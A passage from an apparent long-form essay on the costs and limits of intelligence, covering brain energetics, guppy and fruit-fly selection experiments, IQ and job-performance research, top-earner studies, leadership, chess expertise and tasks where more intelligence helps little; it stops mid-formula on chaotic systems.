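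Natural selection also favors traits only for their effect on reproduction. It would select against a mouse that solved more problems but raised fewer young, even if the mouse's owner preferred a cleverer one. The argument from evolution is therefore evidence about how much intelligence benefits an animal after accounting for its drawbacks, and researchers can measure some of those drawbacks directly.

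### The energy a brain uses

An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 to 25 percent of its energy at rest. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a range of 19 to 24 percent for humans and 9 to 13 percent for chimpanzees. Sending signals between nerve cells uses the largest part of the brain's energy. Young animals use a larger share of their energy on the brain than adults do, sometimes more than half, and in human children this slows the growth of the rest of the body.

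An animal can't save this energy by switching its brain off when it isn't needed. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that a starving body cannot cut the brain's energy supply, and that interruptions generally do lasting harm. Fuel from body fat can meet only 60 to 70 percent of the brain's needs.

Heldstab and colleagues defend the "expensive brain hypothesis", which holds that a species can sustain a larger brain only by taking in more energy or using less for something else. Many larger-brained species eat fruit, insects or meat rather than grass or leaves. Others grow more slowly, or breed later and less often. Humans use up to 800 kilocalories a day more than other great apes. *Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that humans have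 exceptionally high metabolic rates both at rest and when active, whereas other primates trade one off against the other. Human mothers also get help from fathers and other relatives, which probably allowed humans to combine very large brains with fast reproduction.

### Breeding guppies with larger brains

Species differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows what a larger brain does by itself. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) summarizes and defends an experiment that avoided this problem by breeding guppies. In each of three separate populations, the researchers bred one line from the parents with the largest brains for their body size and another from those with the smallest. After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9 percent between the lines.

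To test learning, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a fish's tank and a card with four on the other. For each fish, food always appeared beside the same number of symbols. They then showed the cards without food and noted which side the fish swam to first. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones, while untrained females from the same lines did not differ significantly in which number they preferred.

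The large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females, and produced about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood.

Two other biologists, Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, doubted that the test had measured learning. Large-brained fish might have been hungrier, for example, and so had more practice at finding the food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that every fish had eaten daily, and that large-brained females were no more eager than small-brained ones to take an unfamiliar food. This answers the worry about hunger, but the result still comes from only one task, counting symbols.

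*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* gave the fish a harder test several generations later, when the lines differed by about 15 percent in relative brain size and 12 percent in number of neurons. The 96 females had to learn which of two options brought food, and the researchers repeatedly switched which one did. A fish that grasped the pattern could change its choice after a single mistake. Large-brained fish learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to adopt an efficient strategy like this. The extra brain tissue improved an ability the fish already had but did not give them a more general one.

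Whether a larger brain prolonged a guppy's life depended on its surroundings. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept guppies from these lines in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators. Small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average and large-brained fish 1,044. In an earlier experiment with predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but large-brained males did not. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases in relative brain size* reports that comparisons of wild guppies in Trinidad have been inconsistent, linking heavy predation to larger brains, to smaller brains and to no difference.

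### Do large brains require small guts?

The guppies' smaller guts fit the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995. It holds that better food allowed early humans to manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for a larger brain. But Aiello told National Geographic in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was "a bit concerned with extending the conclusion beyond guppies", and she hoped to see similar research in mammals such as mice.

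Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, tested lines of mice bred for high or low metabolic rates. The mice with a high resting metabolism had bigger guts, but their brains were no larger. They still learned faster to find the bottle of sugar water and to avoid a bitter one. The connections between their brain cells also strengthened more after stimulation, a change that underlies memory. These mice had become better learners by using more energy.

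This is a problem for anyone who treats brain size as a measure of intelligence, but the experiment has limits. It used only one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, so chance could have produced some of the differences, although the gap in how strongly the connections responded was far larger than expected by chance. All the mice ate the same food, so the experiment could not test whether a better diet allows the gut to shrink.

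Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) reported the first test in humans in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*. They scanned 70 young women and estimated whether investment in the brain reduced investment in muscle and other organs. The estimated effect was negative, as predicted, but its margin of error included zero, so the test settled little. They left out the gut because it moves too much to measure easily in a scanner.

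The expensive-tissue hypothesis now has support in guppies, cichlid fish, frogs and toads, but little or none in birds, bats, primates or mammals generally. *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, a study of toads, distinguishes it from the expensive brain hypothesis, under which the energy for a larger brain can come from anywhere. The broader hypothesis has much better support, but it is also harder to refute, because if one organ has not shrunk, the saving may have come from another.

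### Breeding flies that learn better

The biologists Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred fruit flies for their ability to learn. They offered the flies an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later offered both flavours without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Over several dozen generations, the flies became better at learning which flavour to avoid.

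Mery and Kawecki reported in 2003 that when food was scarce, larvae from the improved lines competed less well than larvae from unselected lines. The larvae had never faced the quinine test, so they were at a disadvantage even without having used their improved ability. *The quick are the dead* adds that flies bred for better learning also died sooner, and that those bred for better long-term memory coped less well with drying out.

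The trade-off also appears in the other direction. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that young flies from lines bred for long life learned almost 40 percent less well than ordinary flies.

Since the flies' learning improved under selection, their ancestors must already have varied genetically in learning ability. So a lack of variation cannot explain why ordinary fruit flies learn only moderately well. Either better learning brings wild flies little benefit, or its drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

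But the cost is not always large. *What are the costs of learning?* describes wasps bred to learn quickly. They lived as long as unselected wasps, stored as much fat and produced as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that their learning ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it. A small disadvantage like this could keep learning ability low in the wild if faster learning seldom helped.

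### When learning beats a fixed response

An animal that always does the same thing needs no practice and makes no beginner's mistakes. Learning can do better than fixed behavior only if the right action changes, but if it changes too quickly, what the animal has learned is soon out of date.

Suppose that one of two plants is good to eat and the other is poisonous, and that each day there is a probability $q$ that they swap. If an animal's information was correct $n$ days ago, the probability that it is still correct is:

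$$\frac{1 + (1-2q)^n}{2}$$

An inborn preference is like old information, because natural selection takes many generations to change it. In the table, where all the numbers are invented, an inborn preference is 1,000 days out of date, while a learner relies on something it found out 10 days ago.

| Chance of a swap each day | Inborn preference is right | Learner is right | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
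| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1 point |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56.8% | 99.0% | 42 points |
| 1 in 10 | 50.0% | 55.4% | 5 points |

If learning lowers the animal's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a swap is 1 in 1,000. Learning helps too little to make up for that loss in the most stable world, where the inborn preference is almost always right already, and in the fastest-changing one, where ten-day-old knowledge is little better than a guess.

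In a model by the biologists Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens, whether learning evolves depends on how reliably an animal's experience indicates the best action and how often the same action is best from one generation to the next. If learning had no drawbacks, it should evolve whenever the first quantity is higher than the second. Tests of such predictions were scarce, and in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) complained of having "few hard facts about how learning evolves". They tested the model by setting both quantities for populations of fruit flies. After 30 generations, the combination of the two determined whether the flies had evolved to learn, as Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reported in her thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*.

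In a second experiment, some populations of flies lived where smells were a reliable guide and others where colours were. After 40 generations, each population learned better about the kind of cue that had been reliable for it. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) that the key variable was how reliably a cue, an action and its consequence went together. So even where selection favours learning, it can produce animals that are better at learning about one kind of thing than another.

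These experiments controlled conditions that biologists can rarely measure in nature. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) reports broad agreement that the predictability and timescale of change matter, but notes that "change" means different things in different models.

*The quick are the dead* found that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer after release into the wild. This may be because a bird that changes its behaviour after every surprise abandons habits that are usually right. The finding is a correlation, though, and the slow birds may have differed in other ways.

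### Ecological generalists and specialists

A species can be a generalist without being intelligent. For example, a caterpillar may be able to eat fifty kinds of leaf because of the enzymes in its gut. Ecologists have worked out when the benefits of this kind of breadth outweigh its drawbacks, and their reasoning applies to other drawbacks of generality.

In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins represented the choice between specialist and generalist as a curve. Each axis shows how well an animal does in one of two environments, and the curve marks the best combinations available. In an invented example, a wet specialist leaves 10 offspring in wet conditions and 2 in dry, while a dry specialist does the reverse. A generalist might leave 7 in either if the curve bulges outwards, but only 5 if it bends inwards.

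When each animal's offspring are spread evenly over wet and dry patches, either specialist averages 6, which is less than the generalist with 7 but more than the generalist with 5. But if the whole population has a wet year followed by a dry one, each year's growth multiplies the last. One wet specialist then has 10 × 2 = 20 descendants after two years, while the generalist with 5 has 5 × 5 = 25. A generalist that is worse on average can still win because it never has a very bad year. Specialists do better than these figures if they can seek out the conditions that suit them.

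Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialized AI with a claim from biology, that improving in one niche often reduces performance elsewhere. They cite two reviews, which give the claim less support than the citation suggests. Futuyma and Moreno (1988) found mixed evidence for such trade-offs. Forister and colleagues (2012), who concentrated on insects and the plants they eat, concluded that more complicated explanations were replacing simple genetic trade-offs. They also reported that specialist lineages have evolved into generalists as well as the reverse.

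Later work supports this. In 2009 John Hereford surveyed experiments that moved plants and animals between sites. Native populations did better than newcomers in about 70 percent of cases, but being well adapted to one site usually did little harm to performance at another. Lisa Bono and colleagues suggested in 2017 that trade-offs depend on where a population has been living. If it lives in several environments at once, selection removes genes that do serious harm in any of them. If it lives in only one, genes that would be harmful elsewhere can accumulate. A specialist's weaknesses may therefore come from a lack of selection against them rather than from its strengths.

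### New places and hard winters

The best evidence that intelligence benefits animals in nature comes from animals in unfamiliar places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 cases in which people had introduced birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, seemingly because they invented new ways to feed. Heldstab and colleagues cite similar results for other vertebrates, and lower death rates among larger-brained species.

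There are many exceptions to the pattern that animals facing harder problems have larger brains. Larger-brained lizards and snakes don't live in more complex habitats than smaller-brained ones. Among carnivores, brain size isn't related to how mentally demanding it is to find food. Group-living lemurs face much the same social problems as monkeys but have clearly smaller brains.

In variable environments, the changes that make learning useful can also cut off the food a brain needs. Amphibians and mammals in strongly seasonal habitats tend to have smaller brains. A study of 1,104 mammal species found that hibernators also tend to have smaller brains. Birds that migrate have smaller brains than those that stay put. Orangutans on Borneo, where fruit can be scarce for long periods, have smaller brains than their relatives elsewhere.

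An animal can prepare for food shortages by storing fat instead of relying on intelligence. Across mammals, species with more body fat tend to have smaller brains, perhaps because fat slows an animal down and so reduces what it can gain from being clever. Humans are an exception, with large brains and a lot of body fat.

Birds also have more than one way to survive harsh, unpredictable winters. In 2019, Trevor Fristoe and Carlos Botero compared 2,062 species and found both unusually large and unusually small brains among birds that face such winters. The large-brained birds can look for new food when the usual supply fails. The small-brained birds have guts that can digest plentiful but tough food, and they make up for heavy losses by breeding quickly.

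## How much general intelligence helps people, by kind of task

The g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the correlations between mental tests, is the best-measured case of general ability in any species. This is because psychologists can give people tests and then follow them for decades, whereas biologists often have to guess at an animal's intelligence from the size of its brain.

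The g factor concerns differences between people, so research on it can show whether the more intelligent of two applicants is likely to do better at a job, but not how much the job depends on the intelligence that all the applicants share.

### Predicting who will do a job well

In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of research on hiring and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at .51. A correlation of 0 would mean that test scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. Their estimate was the standard figure for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) then lowered the estimate to .31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

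The old figure came from studies in which the US Employment Service tested people in jobs of medium complexity and supervisors rated their work. The raw correlation was only .28. Hunter first corrected for unreliable ratings, since two supervisors often disagree about the same worker. With a reliability of .60, where 1 would be perfect agreement, this gives:

$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{0.60}} = 0.36$$

His second correction, for range restriction, raised the correlation from .36 to .51. If employers turn away low scorers, the scores of the people they hire vary less than those of the applicants, so a correlation measured among employees comes out too low.

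Sackett and colleagues accept the correction for unreliable ratings but reject the one for the narrower spread of test scores among employees. The employers in these studies hired without seeing the test scores, using some other method such as interviews. That narrows the spread of scores only to the extent that people who do well in interviews also do well on the test. Hunter assumed that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees. This would require the employers' method to correlate at least .80 with the test, and the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find were around .50. At .50, the spread shrinks by no more than a tenth unless an employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. They therefore corrected only for unreliable ratings and averaged the results of four sets of studies, which ranged from .27 to .40.

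Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the decision to leave out the second correction. Other critics object that the new average ignores job complexity, and that supervisors may overlook the knowledge that able workers pick up. But even with the more generous corrections that Sackett and colleagues tried, the estimate reached only .36. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a still lower estimate of .22 for studies from this century.

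The practical meaning of these numbers is easier to see for two applicants picked at random. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the chance that the higher scorer turns out to be the better worker is:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation.

| Correlation | Share of the differences in performance that scores account for | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
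|---|---|---|
| .22 | 5% | 57% |
| .31 | 10% | 60% |
| .51 | 26% | 67% |

With a correlation of .31, an employer who always picks the higher scorer of two applicants will choose the better worker six times in ten, compared with five in ten by tossing a coin. That advantage is small for a firm hiring one person, but it accumulates when an army recruits thousands.

The correlation also varies a lot between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below .13 in about a tenth of them. Several more specific methods predicted performance better on average, including interviews with fixed questions (.42) and tests of job knowledge (.40). Years of experience predicted almost nothing (.07). Job knowledge is not entirely separate from general ability, since the two correlate at .48 and quick learners presumably acquire more job knowledge. Still, an employer who can test that knowledge directly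 has less need for a general test.

Much of the variation probably depends on how complex the work is. Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation between general intelligence and job performance of .58 for professional and managerial jobs but .23 for completely unskilled ones. Without the disputed correction, those figures would be roughly .4 and .15, which still leaves a gap. More general intelligence helps a little in nearly every job, but an employer filling unskilled jobs has little reason to pay extra for it.

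### Whether the benefit levels off

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found no threshold above which higher intelligence stopped going with better outcomes. Many people believe there is one, often at an IQ of 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds. The data covered 48,558 people in four long-running American and British studies. Those who scored higher on ability tests in youth tended to do better on most measures of work, education, health and social life. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the differences between people, depending on the kind of outcome. Allowing for a curved relationship, as a threshold would require, explained only another 0.1 percent on average.

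This is strong evidence about IQs of 120 or 130, but much weaker evidence about the extremes. In a representative sample of that size, only about 65 people would have an IQ above 145.

In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most of whom had IQs above 135. They did well as a group, though his testers had turned away two boys, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, who later won Nobel Prizes in physics. The study couldn't easily distinguish the very able from the extraordinarily able, because an ordinary test is too easy for both.

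The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started in 1971, solved that problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test meant for 17-year-olds. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues then followed children in the top 1 percent for mathematics. Even within that group, the top quarter later earned more doctorates, published more scientific papers and held more patents than the bottom quarter.

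So extra ability continued to help, at least in science. However, the children took a test of mathematics, not of general intelligence. Follow-ups found that those relatively stronger in mathematics tended towards science, and those relatively stronger with words towards the humanities. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a specific talent rather than general intelligence. High scorers may also have got more encouragement and places at better universities.

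The shape of the relationship can differ for other outcomes. In a British cohort, *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* found that people of average ability had the most debt, while the relationship between ability and financial stress was linear. Happiness may not follow success. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* used genetic differences as a natural experiment and estimated that higher intelligence lowers wellbeing. That estimate depends on the assumption that the genes concerned affect wellbeing only through intelligence. Czerwinski (2025) warns that mental health questionnaires may not measure the same thing in people of different intelligence, which would make their scores hard to compare.

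### Top earners in Sweden and Finland

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly all young men. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,387 men with their average wages over 11 years around age 40. Higher earners had higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, average ability stayed at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one person in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) also reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

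Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Moderately able people are far more numerous than brilliant ones, so the lucky ones among them can fill many of the top positions.

Greater ability can still raise people's expected earnings when there is a plateau of this kind. Suppose that half of all brilliant people and a tenth of able people get well-paid jobs, and that a lottery then gives one in ten of these jobholders an enormous salary. The winners are no more intelligent on average than the other jobholders, so ability levels off among high earners. Yet a brilliant person has a 5 percent chance of an enormous salary, compared with 1 percent for an able person. Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the top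 earners are, but someone wondering whether to want more intelligence needs to know how much the most able people earn.

In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) answered both questions with similar data from Finland. He found no plateau in either direction in his main sample of 336,000 men. The top 1 percent of earners averaged a score at the 80th percentile of the army's test. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings averaged 12 percentiles lower, and men at the 80th another 8 lower, so the slope got steeper towards the top. Earnings also rose with ability all the way up. He later reported the same steepening, with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, for more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The abstract of that paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

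Terviö calls the difference from Sweden a mystery. Below the top tenth of earners, the two countries' curves look almost the same. He suggests that the records may separate wages from business income differently, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. The Swedish decline at the very top is also based on few people. Wash Park Prophet observes in *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) that 1 percent of the sample is only about 590 men. Because two much larger samples contradict the plateau, it looks more like a feature of the Swedish data than a general limit on the value of intelligence.

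Intelligence doesn't fully explain high pay. In Finland, scores on a personality test rose with earnings in much the same way as scores on the ability test. The pay advantage from a trait can also change within a few years. Izadi and Tuhkuri (2024), in *Evolving Returns to Personality*, followed half a million Finnish men and found that the pay advantage from cognitive skills shrank between 2001 and 2015, while the advantage from extraversion grew.

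### When a leader is too far ahead of the group

Leadership is a task where too much intelligence might do harm, because a leader's ideas are useless to people who can't follow them. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned this thought into a model. Let $z$ be the number of standard deviations by which a leader's intelligence exceeds the group's average, and $\Phi(z)$ the share of the group who score below the leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow a leader up to one standard deviation above them, and that anyone more intelligent than the leader is a potential critic. The leader's influence is then:

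$$\text{influence}(z) = [\Phi(z) - \Phi(z-1)] - [1 - \Phi(z)]$$

The first bracket is the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader but close enough to understand. The second is the share who are more intelligent. The difference peaks at $z = \tfrac{1}{2} + \ln 2$, or about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. Beyond that point, as the leader's intelligence rises, the audience who can understand shrinks by more than the number of critics does.

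*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on managers in multinational companies. It assumed the managers' staff had an average IQ of about 106, so the model predicted a peak at an IQ near 124. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated 379 managers, of whom 171 had also taken an IQ test and answered every other questionnaire. For eight of ten styles of good leadership, ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. On average, the curve explained an extra 3.4 percent of the differences in ratings, compared with 0.5 percent for a straight line.

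The declining part of the curve depends on very few people. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores were normally distributed, only about ten of the 171 had an IQ above 130. The most intelligent managers also didn't show more of the bad leadership styles, although the researchers had predicted that they would.

The ratings measure how managers come across, which can differ from how well they manage. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders by whether they meet their targets. The paper cites a similar split among US presidents. The more brilliant ones performed better in office but had won their elections by narrower margins. High intelligence may therefore make it harder for leaders to win support, yet still help them decide what to do with it. Simonton's model assumes that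 leaders can't simplify an idea without sounding condescending, and a leader who can might escape the handicap.

### Chess and practice

Psychologists have often used chess to study expertise because it has an objective rating system and a reputation as a game for the very intelligent. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Four broad mental abilities each correlated with chess skill at between .22 and .25, accounting for about 6 percent of the differences in skill. The correlation was higher for numerical ability, at .35, but only .13 for visuospatial ability, which sounds like the talent chess most requires.

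Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, mattered more to beginners. Its correlation with chess skill was .32 among young players and .11 among adults, and .32 among unranked players and .14 among ranked ones. One explanation is that practice replaces reasoning. A beginner has to work out what each move would lead to, while an expert has seen thousands of similar positions and recognizes a good move. If so, people use general intelligence to acquire a skill and need less of it afterwards, much as the fault-prediction programs could run without the AI agents that built them.

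The data cannot confirm this, because the groups being compared differ in several ways. All the adults were ranked players, but most of the young players weren't. Nearly all the unranked players took a chess test, whereas the ranked ones had tournament ratings. The ranked players' ratings also varied less than those of chess players in general, which lowers any correlation. In the five studies that measured IQ, the players averaged 120.5, well above the general population. If less intelligent people tend to avoid the game or give up early, correlations among those who stay will understate how much intelligence helps.

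Brooke Macnamara and colleagues estimated in 2014 that deliberate practice, meaning practice designed to improve performance, accounts for about a quarter of the differences in skill at games. Starting age seems to matter too. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, players who had started by age 12 had a 24 percent chance of reaching international level, compared with 2 percent for later starters.

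Findings about chess may not apply to other tasks. Chess pieces move the same way in every game, so a player can learn recurring patterns. A pianist sight-reading an unfamiliar score has to keep processing new information, and Burgoyne and colleagues suggest that practice cannot replace ability as easily there. Many jobs resemble sight-reading in this respect. Burgoyne and colleagues also cite several studies in which mental ability predicted job performance as well among experienced workers as among new ones.

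### Kanazawa's old and new problems

In 2004 the evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed a more sweeping limit. He argued that general intelligence evolved as a specialized ability for solving problems that our ancestors met too rarely to develop an instinct for, such as a forest fire after a lightning strike. Evolution, he thought, supplied dedicated abilities for problems that came up in every generation, such as finding a mate, raising children or detecting cheats. More intelligent people should therefore do better only at evolutionarily new tasks. In his view, general intelligence looks general today because modern life consists mostly of such tasks, from school exams to tax forms.

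If Kanazawa were right, general intelligence would be useless for much of what people care about most. But Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan pointed out in 2006 that he had confused adaptations with the g factor. Nearly all members of a species share an adaptation, such as the eye, whereas the g factor describes how people differ. Finding that g predicts exam results but not success in marriage would therefore not show what the human capacity for reasoning evolved to do, or whether people use it in their marriages. In 2011 Lars Penke, Borsboom and other colleagues published a further critique of Kanazawa's attempt to join intelligence research with evolutionary psychology.

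Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues tested a central prediction in the same year. They gave 112 people 70 logic puzzles that involved deciding which cards to turn over to check whether somebody had broken a rule. Some rules were arbitrary. Others concerned social exchange or avoiding danger, problems for which evolution should have provided a dedicated ability. People solved these familiar problems more often and faster than the arbitrary ones, as Kanazawa would expect. But those who did well on the familiar problems also tended to do well on the arbitrary ones, and accuracy across all the puzzles correlated with g. Special abilities may make some problems easier for everyone while general intelligence still matters for solving them.

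A puzzle about cheating is still a written test, and solving it is very different from noticing that a friend is lying. Kanazawa could reply that the written format is itself new. But almost any task a researcher can measure has something new about it, so a defender could use that reply to explain away nearly every result. The useful part of his idea is the more modest claim that extra intelligence has less to improve where people already have a reliable instinct.

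### Numerate people and political data

Greater ability can also fail to help when people use it to defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues examined this with 1,111 American adults, in a study that they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. Some participants saw invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
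| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75 percent of the people who used the cream, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't. The cream can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. As expected, people with better numerical skills were more likely to interpret the results correctly.

Other participants saw the same numbers, relabeled as data on whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels so that the ban looked effective to some participants and harmful to others. People now did better when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap was wider among the most numerate. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for the least numerate.

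Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people use their skill selectively, working out the percentages only when they dislike the answer suggested by the first glance. People who can't work out the percentages get the wrong answer either way, so their politics makes less difference.

On this account, numeracy still helps the person who has it. One citizen's mistake about gun laws has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with friends and family can hurt that citizen. The same ability can be bad for the group, because a democracy needs its most numerate citizens to agree on what the data show.

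Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant reported in 2020 that numerate Australians were also more divided over data about climate change. But Emil Persson and colleagues, who fixed their analysis in advance, did not find the extra polarization in 2021. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans in 2023. In Sweden, Thérèse Lind and colleagues gave 1,015 adults data on refugees and crime. Participants read the data in line with their worldview, as Kahan would expect, but the more numerate ones did so less. Political bias in reading data seems to be real, but the larger and more careful tests did not find that numerical ability makes it worse.

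## Tasks on which more intelligence adds little

The people who misread the table on gun laws had all the numbers they needed to answer correctly. On some other tasks, even a perfect reasoner would do no better than an ordinary person or a simple program. Everyone may already be able to get the best possible result, or the necessary information may be missing. Small errors may grow too fast, data may be too scarce, or something other than thinking may be slowing the work. Some of these limits are permanent, but a clever enough person can get around others.

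### Games with nothing left to find

Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if both players play correctly, and a child can learn to play correctly in an afternoon. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a small program can store a correct move for every one. A superintelligent player would draw every game against the program or a child who has learned correct play.

Intelligence can still help in tic-tac-toe against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the first player opens in a corner, every reply except the centre loses to correct play. If the first player opens in the centre, the four edge replies lose and the four corner replies are safe. Against someone who replies at random, the corner opening therefore leads to a winning position seven times in eight, and the centre opening four times in eight. The centre opening may work better against someone who has learned to take the centre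 whenever it is free. A player who understood people would so win more often, but hardly anyone plays tic-tac-toe for stakes that would justify the effort.

Some physical tasks also have a simple solution that leaves little to improve. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes how a baseball player can catch a high ball by looking at it, starting to run, and adjusting speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player reaches the right spot without calculating wind, spin or air resistance. Dogs use the same method to catch Frisbees. A player who could also solve the equations of motion would probably not catch many more balls.

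Chess has a perfect strategy too, but Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that no person or computer can find it, because the search would take far too much computation. Stronger players therefore have plenty of room to improve. Judging how much intelligence can add to a task requires estimating how far today's results fall short of the best possible result, not just knowing that one exists.

Chollet has suggested that intelligence has an upper limit. In posts discussed on the blog Noahpinion, he calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. He defines intelligence as the efficiency of turning experience into skill. Under that definition there must be some limit, because no learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains. This doesn't show that people are close to the limit, though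 Chollet thinks that even smart humans have not quite reached it.

### Information that nobody can reach

A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length, called its hash. Computing the hash is easy, but a good hash function makes it practically impossible to recover the text from the hash. Yudkowsky uses this to construct a problem in which someone picks a long random string, publishes only its hash, and asks for the original. If the hash function really is secure, even against quantum computers, no general intelligence that fits inside the physical universe can find the answer. A tiny program can give the answer immediately if the person who set the problem has stored it in the program.

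Suppose the random string is 256 bits long, which allows about $10^{77}$ possibilities. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one part in $10^{41}$. A computer a million times faster would still have covered less than one part in $10^{35}$.

Yudkowsky allows that someone could get around the problem by inspecting the little program or tricking it into revealing the string. An intelligent burglar would likewise look for the piece of paper with the password on it. The example also assumes that nobody will find a mathematical shortcut through the hash function. So it shows that intelligence is useless to someone who has only the hash and no shortcut, but not that nobody can ever learn the string.

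He also warns against concluding from such cases that humans' ability to learn so much more than chimpanzees is unremarkable, or that there is no reason to expect an AI to make a similar jump. Humans and chimpanzees both fail to reverse the hash and to learn patternless functions, so these failures have no bearing on how many other tasks general intelligence helps with.

In other cases, nobody has collected the information. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Physicists have invented many theories but have too little data from particle accelerators to choose between them. Bayes' rule shows why thinking harder may not help. For two theories A and B:

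$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{data})}{P(B \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid A)}{P(\text{data} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both theories predict the existing data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the data don't change the odds between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The same problem arises when the missing information is an expert's private judgment.

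The best reply is that people don't always know what they can learn from their data. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for more than fifty years, but nobody had thought of the theory that it supported. A more intelligent physicist might find a similar use for old accelerator results, although there may be nothing new to find in them.

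### Errors that grow

Consider a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.482916…, the next numbers are 0.82916…, 0.2916… and 0.916…. The rule is deterministic, but someone who knows only the first six decimal places of the starting number knows nothing about the number six steps later, because it depends only on the seventh decimal place and those after it. Even a perfect reasoner with those six digits could predict no further. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely gives one more digit, which extends the prediction by one step.

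Systems in which small errors grow exponentially like this are called chaotic. If an error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at size $\varepsilon$, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size $E$, the forecast lasts for:

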